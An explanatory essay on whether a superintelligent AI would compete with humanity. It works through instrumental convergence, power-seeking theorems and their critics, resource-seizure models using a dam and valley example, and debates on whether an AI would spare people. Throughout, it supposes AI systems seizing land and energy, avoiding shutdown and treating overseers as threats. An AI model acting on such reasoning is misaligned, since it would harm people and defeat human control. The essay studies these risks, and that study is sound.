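# Would a superintelligent AI treat humanity as a competitor? The resource argument and the colonial analogy

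## What would it mean for an AI to treat humanity as a competitor?

Some researchers argue that a sufficiently capable AI system would compete with people for land, energy, raw materials and control over events. Their reasoning is roughly that a system can do more of almost anything if it has more resources, and that people are already using the nearest ones. The system would not have to hate anybody. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, published two early papers on the idea in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it further in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) brought it to a wider public in 2025 with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some writers add a comparison with European colonisation.

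### The terms

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, including planning and persuasion. A machine that argued better than the best trial lawyers and did better physics than the best physicists would be on its way to qualifying. AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, is far from qualifying because it could only play Go. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) deliberately sets a lower bar. He worries about any system that beats the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as hacking or scientific research, and that makes plans with a fair understanding of what it would gain from power. So parts of the argument may apply well before any AI is superintelligent.

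An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from those its makers intended, or from what is good for people. Carlsmith uses the word only in the first sense. His example is a system that runs the electricity grid for two towns and, because its objectives are flawed, sends power to only one of them during certain storms. Poor performance alone is not misalignment. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price was still trying to do what its owner wanted.

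A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's deliberately odd example is counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. Bostrom's example is filing a tax return, which few people want to do for its own sake but which prevents trouble that would interfere with their other goals. In a passage that the Future of Life Institute quotes, Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, writes that a capable AI system would acquire physical and computational resources "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its ...".

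Bostrom also holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. On that view, a superintelligence could care only about sand. He uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the further claim that agents with very different final goals tend to share some instrumental ones.

### One valley, five relations

Suppose an AI has a final goal, whatever it may be, that more computing would serve. To get more computing, it needs flat land for data centres and electricity to run them, and the nearest suitable land and electricity are in a river valley where people live. The AI could stand in at least five different relations to those people, which are easy to confuse because the people may end up badly off in most of them. One way to distinguish these relations is to ask whether the AI's plans would go better, worse or the same if everybody moved out of the valley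 overnight.

The AI competes with the valley's residents if both want the same land and power, and the AI's plans would go better if the residents left because it could use what they had been using. This requires their combined demand to exceed the supply. For example, if the dam produces 1,000 megawatts, the residents use 400 and the AI can use 500, they aren't competing, because 100 megawatts are left over. If the AI expands until it can use 800, they become competitors, even though the AI's opinion of the residents, if it has one, hasn't changed. Total demand is then 1,200 megawatts, so every megawatt the AI draws beyond 600 is one the residents go without.

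Two parties therefore compete over a resource only when both want it and together they want more of it than there is. If the AI ran on a fuel the residents had no use for, it could use any amount without depriving them of anything. If somebody built a second dam, the shortage would end, at least until the AI found a use for that power as well.

Control is harder to share than electricity. If the residents and the AI each want the final say over when the dam opens its sluices, they can't both have it, however much anyone builds.

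The residents are a threat if they can stop the AI from reaching its goals, whether or not they use any electricity. They might cut the transmission line or persuade a court to order a shutdown. Yudkowsky and Soares add in *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might force the first to divide its resources or destroy it. As with a shortage, the AI does better if the residents leave, but the remedy is different. A guarantee that the residents will never interfere would remove the threat, but if electricity were short, the AI would still need another supply, such as a second dam.

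An AI might also want the residents as raw material, in which case it would use their bodies rather than drive them away. Bostrom mentions this motive alongside the previous one in a footnote: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that living things store energy, and that an AI would gain by harvesting them whenever this yields more than it takes. In the valley, that means burning the forests, the crops and the inhabitants in the power station. He recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, but admits that he has not checked the figure in years. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that this gain is negligible compared with the time an AI would lose by keeping the Earth habitable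 while it industrialised. This looks like the weakest of the five motives.

An AI could also harm people who are irrelevant to its plans. Suppose it builds on an empty plateau above the valley and generates its own power there, and its waste heat dries up the streams below. Whether the residents stay or go makes no difference to it. They suffer because avoiding the harm would have taken effort or resources, and the AI's goals gave it no reason to use them that way. Carlsmith's grid system is another example, since the second town goes dark even though the system's goals don't require anything the town has. Christiano thinks this kind of damage, in which the by-products of rapid industry wreck the climate, is much more important than some of the more exotic scenarios.

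An AI can compete with people without paying attention to them. Soares's own comparison, in an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), is with ants dying under skyscrapers. The builders ignore the ants, but they want the ground the ants live on, so by the definition above they are competing with them for it. Soares also suggests that an AI might enclose the sun to collect its energy and leave the Earth to freeze. That too would be competition, even if the AI ignored people, because people want sunlight and the plan would leave none for them.

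Finally, the residents may have something to sell. Perhaps they know how to maintain the turbines, and supplying them with electricity in return takes the AI fewer resources than building machines for the job. Its plans then go worse if they leave. Trade is the only one of the five relations that gives the AI a reason of its own to want people alive and working. Bostrom warns that this reason may not last, since an AI that cooperates because cooperation gets it more decimals of pi will stop once it expects to get more by destroying humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to happen because, they argue in *Resources for Chapter 5*, also on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

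The same people can have several of these relations to an AI at once. For example, the mechanics who keep the turbines running also use energy to heat their homes, and they know how to break a turbine.

### Competition, hostility and indifference

Hostility means wanting somebody to come to harm. A hostile AI would try to harm the residents even if the dam produced more power than anyone could use. Indifference means giving their welfare no weight, for or against, so an indifferent AI harms them only where the harm is useful or where avoiding it would hinder its goals. Competition describes the situation two parties are in, and even friends can compete.

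Most people who worry about superintelligence reject the idea that it would compete with humanity out of hostility. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for the London think tank Sapience Project, concluded that nearly all informed accounts trace the danger to indifference and dismiss spontaneous malevolence as a human trait projected onto machines. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) had likewise found no reason to expect "lust for power" in systems that do not share our evolutionary history.

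Christiano is less sure that an AI would be indifferent to humanity. He thinks many kinds of mind would care at least slightly, one way or the other, about the civilisation that created them, and he says one way things could go badly is that AI systems might "just not like humans very much". Soares answered that his post covers only an AI that does not care at all, and that whether AI systems will be like that needs a separate argument. That is a fair answer, but his conclusion then depends on a claim about AI psychology on which he and Christiano disagree.

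### Attitude and behaviour

To "regard" someone as a competitor can mean having certain attitudes towards them or simply competing with them. A shopkeeper who regards the shop across the road as a competitor has beliefs about it, watches its prices and perhaps resents it. Two saplings in a clearing compete without any such attitudes, each shading the other as it grows towards the light. The resource argument requires only the behaviour. If an AI reliably acts to secure land and power that the residents also want, the residents lose them, whatever happens inside the machine. Soares says a common misconception about his view is that it requires a machine to be conscious before it can be dangerous.

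The argument does need more behaviour than a sapling shows. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that when they write that an AI "wants" something, they mean that it steers reliably towards some outcome, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change. They make no claim about feelings. *The Road to Wanting*, on the same site, compares some simpler cases. A rock rolling downhill wants nothing, but an object that kept changing course to avoid getting stuck in ravines would be behaving as though it wanted to reach the bottom. A thermostat does only a little of this. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it runs the heater for ever without detecting the fault.

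Suppose a program in the valley makes an offer for a field and is refused. If it just sends the same offer again every morning, it is about as worrying as the thermostat. If it tries the neighbour next and then works to get the planning rules changed, it is behaving as though it wants land. Carlsmith uses a similar standard. He asks whether treating a system as a planner with objectives predicts what it will do, regardless of the algorithm it runs.

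Some critics dispute this step. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book on the blog Computational Complexity, grants that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but questions whether anyone should reason about AI as though it had preferences. A commenter raises a more specific objection to *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, a post on the forum LessWrong which argues that skill at long projects and want-like behaviour are more or less the same fact. The commenter replies that a system might be excellent at working out which action would produce the most X without itself pursuing X. The proposed test is to ask the system about Y instead. If it answers just as well and shows no lingering preference for X, the goal came from whoever asked the question rather than from the system.

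The objection seems right for a system that only answers questions, and Carlsmith agrees to the extent that he does not count a program that only writes a business plan on request as a planner in his sense. The objection is much weaker once someone lets the system act on its answers. A program with a budget and instructions to expand computing capacity has a goal for as long as the job lasts, and it makes little difference to the residents that a person supplied it.

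### The colonial analogy

When Europeans reached the Americas, Australia and Africa, they repeatedly used their greater power to take land, labour and lives from the people already there. According to the colonial analogy, a superintelligence would have a similar advantage over humanity, so humanity should expect similar treatment.

The case for competition in the valley rests on what the AI wants, what the residents want, how much there is of what they want, and who can stop whom. A reader could check each of these without having heard of Cortés. Carlsmith treats a related analogy similarly. Some people argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, and that humans should therefore think twice about building something more intelligent than themselves. He finds this suggestive but "far from airtight", because chimpanzees are cleverer than mice and have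 never controlled their fate. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will shape many aspects of how they build AI. He bases his main case on the incentives of planning agents rather than the analogy.

The colonial analogy and the argument about competition should be tested separately. If colonial history is a poor guide, a dam that produces 1,000 megawatts still can't supply humans and an AI with more than that between them. Even a very close historical match wouldn't establish whether an AI would want what the colonists wanted.

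## Why might an AI without ill will want what people have?

The usual answer is the resource argument, which Omohundro set out in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that computing and physical action both use space, time, matter and energy, and wrote, "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources" (quoted in *Instrumental convergence*, an article on the reference site Arbital).

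### From almost any goal to more resources

Bostrom listed acquiring resources among the instrumental goals he expected many kinds of agents to share, along with surviving, keeping the goals they have, thinking more clearly and improving their technology. Critics dispute these goals separately. For example, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals, but that doesn't affect the argument about resources.

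The Arbital article contains a test for whether a goal gives an AI a use for unlimited energy. A goal passes if, for any plan the AI might follow, some other plan uses one more joule and serves the goal slightly better. The goal of making as many paperclips as possible obviously passes. The goal of keeping a single button pressed also passes, though less obviously. A small weight would hold the button down, but it might slip, or somebody might remove it. The AI could build a fortress around the button and then store energy for repairs, and each addition would slightly raise its chance of success. The goal of a flourishing civilisation passes too, because more energy would support more people for longer. So the fact that an AI wants more resources doesn't show that its goal is sinister.

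By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares expected an AI to have messier goals than making paperclips. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine one that cares about perhaps ten million strange things. Many of those might be easy to satisfy, but a single open-ended preference would give the AI a use for whatever resources are left over. They add that it would prefer plans in which nobody else makes the important decisions, and fast plans over slow ones, because a plan that takes a week has fewer chances to go wrong than one that takes a century. If they are right, the AI would have some reason to take resources soon and without asking.

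The Arbital article acknowledges a gap in this reasoning. To predict that an AI will do something, we have to show that doing it is better than the alternatives, not just better than doing nothing. Paying $20,000 for a flight to San Francisco gets you there, but it's a bad idea if somebody else sells the ticket for $400. "Get more resources" covers so many possible plans that "get no more resources" will rarely be better, but "take the power station in the valley" is much more specific and has many more alternatives.

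### A world divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model of when taking resources is an agent's best option. The model's world consists of *n* regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. Actions change a region's state and can use up or produce resources. The agent's utility is a sum, *U* = *U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₙ, in which each term depends only on how one region ends up. The agent follows whichever feasible plan makes the total highest. It is indifferent to a region if that region's term is the same whatever happens there.

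Suppose people live in a region to which the agent is indifferent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan takes something from it under the following conditions:

- Some course of action there produces new resources and pays back whatever it uses. They call this a "cheap lunch". Building solar panels would be one, since panels cost energy to make and later return it.
- The agent can cover the initial outlay from resources its plans elsewhere leave idle.
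- The proceeds allow a better result in the other regions than the agent could reach without them.

The proof replaces any plan that leaves the people's region alone with one that takes the cheap lunch there and uses the resources gained in other regions. The people's region contributes the same utility under both plans, because the agent doesn't care what happens there, but the other regions now contribute more. The original plan therefore wasn't optimal.

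Even if the agent had no use elsewhere for what it took from the people, at least one optimal plan would still involve taking it. In that case, the agent is indifferent between taking from the people and leaving them alone.

The result also covers an agent that cares a little about what happens in the people's region. Suppose the state of that region can change the agent's utility by at most Δ. The agent still takes the region's resources if using them elsewhere would raise its utility by more than Δ.

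The theorem guarantees only that the agent takes something. To show how much it might take, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a toy world, the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of cells, each set to 0 or 1. The agent can burn a cell, which yields one unit of energy but makes the cell permanently unusable. It can also use one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1.

In a simple example, a world has two regions, a plateau and a valley, with ten cells each. The plateau cells all start at 0, and the valley cells are arranged the way the valley's residents like them. The AI wants as many 1s as possible on the plateau and is indifferent to the valley. If it leaves the valley alone, the best it can do is burn five plateau cells for the energy to turn the other five into 1s. If it burns the whole valley, it has enough energy to turn all ten plateau cells into 1s, which doubles its score.

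If getting into the valley takes energy, because it is far away or the residents resist, the AI must first burn plateau cells to supply that energy.

| Plateau cells | Cost of entering the valley | 1s if the AI leaves the valley alone | 1s if it takes the valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 20 | 6 | 10 | 12 |

If getting into the valley takes three units of energy, taking it is still worthwhile, even though the AI must burn cells it cares about to get in. The listed conditions are therefore sufficient to make the AI take the valley, but not necessary. If getting in takes six units, taking the valley is no longer worthwhile. The AI would still get ten units of energy from it, but would have only four plateau cells left to use them on.

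The last row seems to me the most instructive. The valley and its defences are unchanged, but the AI now has a bigger plateau to fill, so taking the valley is worthwhile again. Defences that deter an AI with modest plans may not deter one with large plans.

Concern for the residents could also protect them. Suppose entry is free and the plateau has ten cells, but the AI values a wholly untouched valley as much as six 1s. Leaving the valley alone is then worth eleven and taking it is worth ten, so the AI leaves it. If the AI valued an untouched valley at only four, it would take the valley.

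But the AI has to have the right kind of concern. In the Bit Universe, an AI that wants 1s in the valley as well as on the plateau will burn almost every cell in the valley or set it to 1. The residents lose their own arrangement even though the AI now cares what happens in the valley.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model is a simplification. Its agent knows what every plan will lead to and stands outside the world it acts on. They concede that the model can't be used to predict when an agent with limited foresight would start behaving like this, although they expect a powerful one to do so if it could work out how. The model also takes as given the resources needed to enter the valley. Whether a real AI would lose enough by sparing the Earth to matter depends as much on physics and engineering as on rationality.

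### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Alexander Turner and colleagues took a different approach in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), comparing what would be best under many different goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains their result in detail before criticising it.

Turner and colleagues model an agent that moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. A state's power is roughly how well the agent can expect to do from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have. Suppose that for every option the agent has from state A, it has one with the same structure from state B, and that B also offers others. They prove that B then gives the agent at least as much power as A for most reward functions. They also prove that heading for B tends to be the best move, provided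 that the agent can't reach either state's options by another route.

"Most" here means that if we shuffle any assignment of rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many shufflings favour B as favour A. For example, suppose an agent must end up in one of three states, with rewards of 1, 2 and 3 shared out among them, one each. In one state it is switched off, and it can reach the other two only by staying on. The rewards can be assigned in six ways, and in four of them the state worth 3 requires staying on, so the best plan avoids being switched off in two-thirds of cases.

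The theorem assumes that the agent behaves optimally and that its goal takes the form of rewards added up over time. It doesn't model the agent's training or establish that such an agent would take resources from people. Turner and colleagues conjectured this about agents that care almost as much about later rewards as about early ones.

Thorstad thinks counting states proves less than it seems to. He imagines replacing the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can wander through forever but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that the agent will tend to go there. So either developers have an easy way to neutralise a dangerous AI, or the number of states doesn't reliably predict what an agent will do.

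He also doubts that shuffled rewards reveal much about any actual agent. He would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. Swapping the values he places on those two acts would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list would create many more shufflings in which he does something terrible. But the number of possible crimes didn't make him more likely to become a criminal. I find this persuasive as an objection to simply counting shufflings. It is less reassuring about AI training, since someone still has to show that the training works as well as an ordinary upbringing.

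### How strong is the tendency?

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, considers an AI whose developers had so little control over its goals that they might as well have drawn them at random. He argues that rationality alone would give such an AI only a few biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its desires (as Bostrom expected), and towards choices that give it more choices later.

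The bias in an AI's choices can be small. In a draft of the paper, Gallow shows that with two options and a single decision, an AI with random goals is equally likely to prefer either. In his example with three options, the AI has a 38 per cent chance of choosing the one that leaves least to chance, against 33 and 29 per cent for the others. Without any bias, each would have a 33 per cent chance. It isn't obvious that taking over a dam would leave less to chance than leaving it alone.

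Gallow also argues that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him with his goals, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because he values the money less than the time it would take to get it.

But the tendency isn't always slight. In another case in the draft, an AI can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are a hundred prizes and the AI can commit to a plan, one plan takes the first prize and the other ninety-nine wait, so an AI with random goals will almost certainly wait on the first day. Gallow rightly distinguishes keeping choices open from gathering resources or power, but in practice one is often a means to the other.

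Readers might object that nobody draws an AI's goals at random. Gallow agreed with critics online that the way he spread probability over desires was the place to object, and asked what they would use instead. He had chosen it to be charitable to a thesis that is supposed to hold whatever the AI wants. That seems fair to me. Anyone who thinks real AI systems will have more dangerous goals than random ones needs to explain how developers' training would produce those goals.

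Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more support for the original claim. He treats power as the range of outcomes, and probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one position allows an AI everything another does and something more, an AI with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If that position extends the AI's possibilities in every direction, the AI will almost certainly choose it, and will accept some risk to get there. Money, energy and computing power might work like this, because they raise the chance of success at many different things.

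Most real choices involve giving up one possibility to gain another, and then there may be no answer to which position is more powerful. Tarsney's proof of this can be illustrated with four outcomes. In one position, the AI can rule out any single outcome, leaving a one-in-three chance of each of the others. In the other, it can raise the chance of any single outcome to one in two, leaving a one-in-six chance of each of the rest.

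An AI that is happy with every outcome except one disaster prefers the power to rule out an outcome, because ruling out the disaster guarantees that it will be satisfied. The power to make one outcome more likely would give it only a five-in-six chance. An AI that wants only one outcome prefers this second power, which gives it a one-in-two chance of getting that outcome instead of one in three. The appeal of a power therefore depends on the AI's goal, unless the power is great enough to secure any outcome.

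Near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost anything with near certainty, is an important exception. It would attract almost any agent of the kind Tarsney describes, unless the agent's prospects were already very good or seeking power had very serious drawbacks. If future AI systems live among many others of similar strength, where grabbing power is risky and rules out other things they want, he thinks the general argument may be of little use for predicting their behavior. He adds that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough reason to worry. This partly answers Gallow's objection, since even a weak tendency can be too dangerous to accept.

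What an AI does would depend on how strongly it wants something, as well as on what it wants. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, writing in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, observe that states seek power without destroying every rival, perhaps because they place at least a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere. Thorstad similarly says that he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. These comparisons show that having a use for something doesn't settle what an AI will do, though they don't show that it would have such scruples.

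### Enough, or always more?

Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that an action promotes a goal only by comparison with some other action. Almost any AI would do better with an extreme amount of resources than with none, but that is frightening only if those are the only two options. The frightening claim is that almost any AI would do better with an extreme amount than with a moderate amount, and Sharadin thinks this is false. If he wants a stick of gum from the corner shop, he is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. He even suggests, half seriously, that a basic income for AI systems would remove the danger Bostrom describes.

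One reply is that the button example applies here too. An AI that wants only gum might use the rest of its million to guard against the shop running out. Sharadin believes such reasons would usually be extremely weak, and he is probably right. But a weak reason is enough if there is no reason against acting on it. An ordinary shopper doesn't hire guards for a stick of gum because the money and effort would be better spent on something else. An AI with a single goal has nothing else to spend them on, although it would still have to consider the risk that hiring guards would somehow make it lose the gum.

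Time limits can reduce an AI's reasons to acquire resources. In Gallow's draft, an AI that wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources, because hoarding would delay the milk. An AI that must finish a calculation by Friday has no use for a dam that it can't complete for ten years. But it might want an existing power station more than a patient AI would, and people are probably using that station.

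Goals that are easy to satisfy have a different weakness: they don't by themselves stop an AI from taking more than it needs. If the AI on the plateau wants five 1s and is indifferent to any more, it can get them without the valley. But if entering the valley has no drawbacks for the AI, its goal gives it no reason to stay out, and if cells sometimes fail, it has a reason to store energy for repairs. In the Arbital article's account, an AI that will take only what its task needs must therefore have goals it can satisfy in a limited space and time with limited effort, and must also treat its wider effects on the world as undesirable. Engineers would have to build in both properties deliberately, and if they failed, the AI would again have the ordinary incentive to acquire more.

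Benson-Tilsen and Soares raise another problem with "satisficing", the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting any option that is good enough. An AI that satisfices might decide that the easiest way to get a good enough result is to build another AI that maximises.

Yudkowsky responds to proposals for less driven AI by arguing that developers keep building systems that try harder. A system that gives up early is less useful than one that finds a way round the problem, so its developer will keep improving it until it stops giving up. Tarsney notes that systems that carry out complex plans on their own can replace human labour, which might make them enormously valuable.

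I think this answer is right about effort, but a system could work relentlessly to book a flight and then stop, wanting nothing more, once it has the ticket. The answer is stronger for jobs without a natural end, such as increasing a company's profits, and many owners will want AI systems to do those. Even so, it is a prediction about what companies will build and customers will buy, not a consequence of the nature of intelligence, so people could make it false by choosing differently.

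### When wanting more becomes competition

The argument needs different premises for different conclusions. For an AI merely to want more resources, two things must be true:

1. It chooses its actions by what it expects them to achieve, reliably enough that its goals predict its behaviour.
2. At least one of its goals would still go better with more of some resource, after allowing for everything it already has.

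For it to compete with people, there must also be a shortage, like the one at the dam:

3. The AI and people together want more of the same resource than there is.

Tarsney shows why the claim that power is scarce needs its own argument. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could have whatever topping they asked for. Each has complete power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Power becomes scarce when agents want different things and won't give way.

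Competition still doesn't mean that the AI will take what people have. That requires two more premises:

4. Taking it leaves the AI better off than any alternative, including finding another supply, trading or making do, once it has counted the cost and the risk of failure.
5. Nothing else the AI values, such as the welfare of the people concerned or an aversion to seizing things, outweighs the gain.

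None of these premises involves ill will. The theorems mainly support the second premise and the conclusion that follows if the others hold. They can't establish how much of the resource the AI's goals require, how scarce it is, or how difficult or risky it would be to take it from people who want to keep it.

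## Would it leave people a small share of a large universe?

An AI that can leave the Earth has access to far more resources than one dam provides. The Sun emits about two billion times as much light as the Earth receives, and the galaxy contains at least a hundred billion other stars. So perhaps a superintelligence would go elsewhere for resources. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), attributes this idea to effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, and uses arithmetic to argue against it.

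### The sunlight calculation

Suppose an AI surrounds the Sun with a Dyson shell, a layer of collectors that captures all its light. To keep the Earth alive, the AI would have to leave a gap. From the Sun, the Earth is a disc of radius *R* at a distance *d*, and by the time the light gets that far it has spread over a sphere of radius *d*. The Earth's share is therefore

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m / 3.0 × 10¹¹ m)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

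or about one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky compares the AI to the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. The same share of that fortune is $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he would never miss it. Even if he threw $77 at things at random, he would run out of money after 2.2 billion of them, and there are many more things than that to spend $77 on.

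An AI with no interest in people would do very slightly worse by leaving the gap, and would gain nothing in return. If it wants every watt, it is competing with people for sunlight no matter how much there is.

The argument does require some AI to want all, or nearly all, of the available energy. Yudkowsky again relies on what developers would do. He says that if an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another.

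Yudkowsky says explicitly that his reply concerns superintelligences that don't care about people. Arnault could easily spend $77 on a biscuit, but Yudkowsky says that whether he would depends almost entirely on whether he wants it. Several commenters on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* still thought Arnault was an odd example. One estimated that he has given about $100 million to charity, which would cover 1.3 million requests for $77. Another suggested a different story, in which you founded a company that made $77 a year, Arnault seized it and built it into one that makes $170 billion, and you now ask for your $77 back as a pension so that you don't starve. The real Arnault would probably pay. These comments don't refute Yudkowsky, since Arnault is a human with some sympathy for other humans, but they show how little sympathy it would take to grant the request.

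### How much would it have to care?

Let everything the AI could do with all its resources be worth 1 to it, and let people's survival be worth an additional *w*. If sparing people uses up a share *s* of the resources, the AI gets 1 − *s* + *w* by sparing them and 1 by not sparing them. It spares them if

*w* > *s*.

With *s* at 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, a weight of one billionth is enough. Scaled to Arnault's fortune, people's survival would be worth $170 to him and cost him $77. If the weight were one ten-billionth, survival would be worth only $17 to him, so he would not pay the $77.

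The inequality assumes that the last unit of resources is worth as much to the AI as the first. If it is worth less, an even smaller *w* would be enough.

Keeping people alive might also take much less than all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Yudkowsky himself points out that a human body runs on 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would power all of humanity. That would cost Arnault about 0.036 cents. This figure covers the energy in people's food but not the light needed to grow it. Crops store perhaps one per cent of the light that falls on them, so farming under lamps would take something like a hundred times as much energy, which would still cost Arnault less than four cents.

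### Is sunlight the right thing to measure?

The Earth's share of the available matter is much bigger than its share of the sunlight. The Earth has about 1/450 of the mass of the Sun's planets, which on Arnault's scale is $380 million. Most of the rest is hydrogen and helium in Jupiter and Saturn. The Earth makes up about half the mass of the four rocky planets, and the whole asteroid belt has less than a thousandth of the Earth's mass. An AI that wanted rock and metal would give up a lot by leaving the Earth alone, at least until it could reach other stars.

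The AI would also start on Earth, so its first mines, power stations and rocket factories would be here. For a while they would be practically everything it had. Going into space wouldn't require it to leave the Earth alone. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares points out that an AI can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere.

For an AI that can reach other galaxies, the main drawback of sparing people is probably delay. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, guesses that keeping people alive would slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, but only over billions of years. If we take five billion years as the timescale, a month is one part in 60 billion. Greenblatt estimates that an AI that kept people alive would lose well under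 a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, and thinks it would probably still lose less than a billionth if it also preserved the Earth's environment. Keeping people only as uploads, which are computer emulations of their brains, might reduce the loss to a trillionth.

These figures are for a patient AI. If an AI instead values each year's results ten per cent less than the previous year's, a month's delay reduces the total value it can expect by about 0.9 per cent. That loss is roughly twenty million times the sunlight figure, and a *w* of one billionth is far too small to outweigh it. Greenblatt adds, reasonably, that an impatient AI would have less reason to attempt a takeover and more reason to accept a deal.

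A race between AI systems could make even a patient AI hurry. If they all slow down for a few days, together they lose almost nothing, but if only one does, its rivals may take most of what it would have had. In the comments on Soares's post, Christiano called conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

Fast industry also produces heat. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) notes that computing turns energy into heat, so more computing on the Earth means more heat. People release about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If machines running on nuclear fusion released another 120,000, the Earth would have to radiate twice as much heat. A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so its temperature would be multiplied by the fourth root of two. On that simple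 estimate, the Earth's average surface temperature would rise from 288 kelvin to about 342, or from 15°C to 69°C. Nobody could live outdoors, even if the AI had left people all their land and sunlight.

The AI could put the machines in orbit instead, but that takes time. Greenblatt thinks an AI with only a very small motive to preserve people might let the oceans boil and keep them in a shelter.

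A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay makes a related distinction between caring a little and caring enough. Suppose an AI would pay a dollar to keep you alive. That may be enough while the Earth has air and farmland. Once the AI starts taking the planet apart, air, food and somewhere to live become expensive manufactured goods that a dollar won't buy.

### Would it care even slightly?

Christiano thinks a superintelligent AI might well leave people a small share of the universe. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being “slightly ‘nice’”?* (2024) collects his exchanges with Soares and others on the question. He defines an agent's "kindness" as the share of its resources it would spend on helping weaker agents get what they want, and thinks humanity's share would be well over a millionth. Humans are the only smart minds anyone has observed, so he finds it strange to be confident that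 an AI's share would be less than a trillionth.

He also argues from how messy preferences are. If a mind has a trillion loosely related preferences, only one of them has to be kind. Training would hardly select against such a small preference, because acting on it takes almost no resources.

One objection is that humans became kind for reasons that don't apply to machines. *Niceness is unnatural*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that people can often tell who really cares about them and who only wants a deal, and that those who only want a deal do less well. A superintelligence might never live in a society like that. Christiano replies that AI systems face other pressures to be kind, because they learn by imitating people, many of whom are kind, and developers expect them to behave kindly. He concedes that evolution shaped human kindness while humans were still fairly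 stupid, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. He agrees that the AI will eventually lose its kindness if kindness is a serious handicap in enough of that training.

Soares's main reply is that an AI could satisfy the preferences of weak agents in many ways, and that most of them would be bad for the agents. An AI might grant people's every wish, and only those who wished most carefully would survive. He also asks whether it would satisfy a baby's current preferences or let the baby grow up. He doubts that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He suspects that if we met a young alien civilisation, we would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than give it what it asked for.

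According to this objection, people can lose even if *w* is greater than *s*, if the AI could spend the same resources on something it likes better, such as an edited version of humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their book's website, that human conservationists might well edit agonising parasites out of nature if they could, and that an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to make some edits too. Or it might count almost all life forms as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

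Christiano answered that someone who is trying to help normally tries something else when the beneficiaries hate the help. People can say clearly that they don't want to die. By the end of the exchange, Soares moved somewhat towards the view that an AI with more or less random drives would keep people around and warp them rather than kill them. He thought the argument might support a probability of at least one in a thousand, though he hadn't settled on a figure.

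Oliver Habryka, who also took part, expects that the idea of kindness would stop making sense to a powerful enough mind once it thought the idea through. Such a mind might see no reason to favour the beings who happen to exist over better ones it could create. Christiano took this partly as a claim about people, and said he didn't believe humans who reflected for long enough would give up 99 per cent of their kindness to existing creatures.

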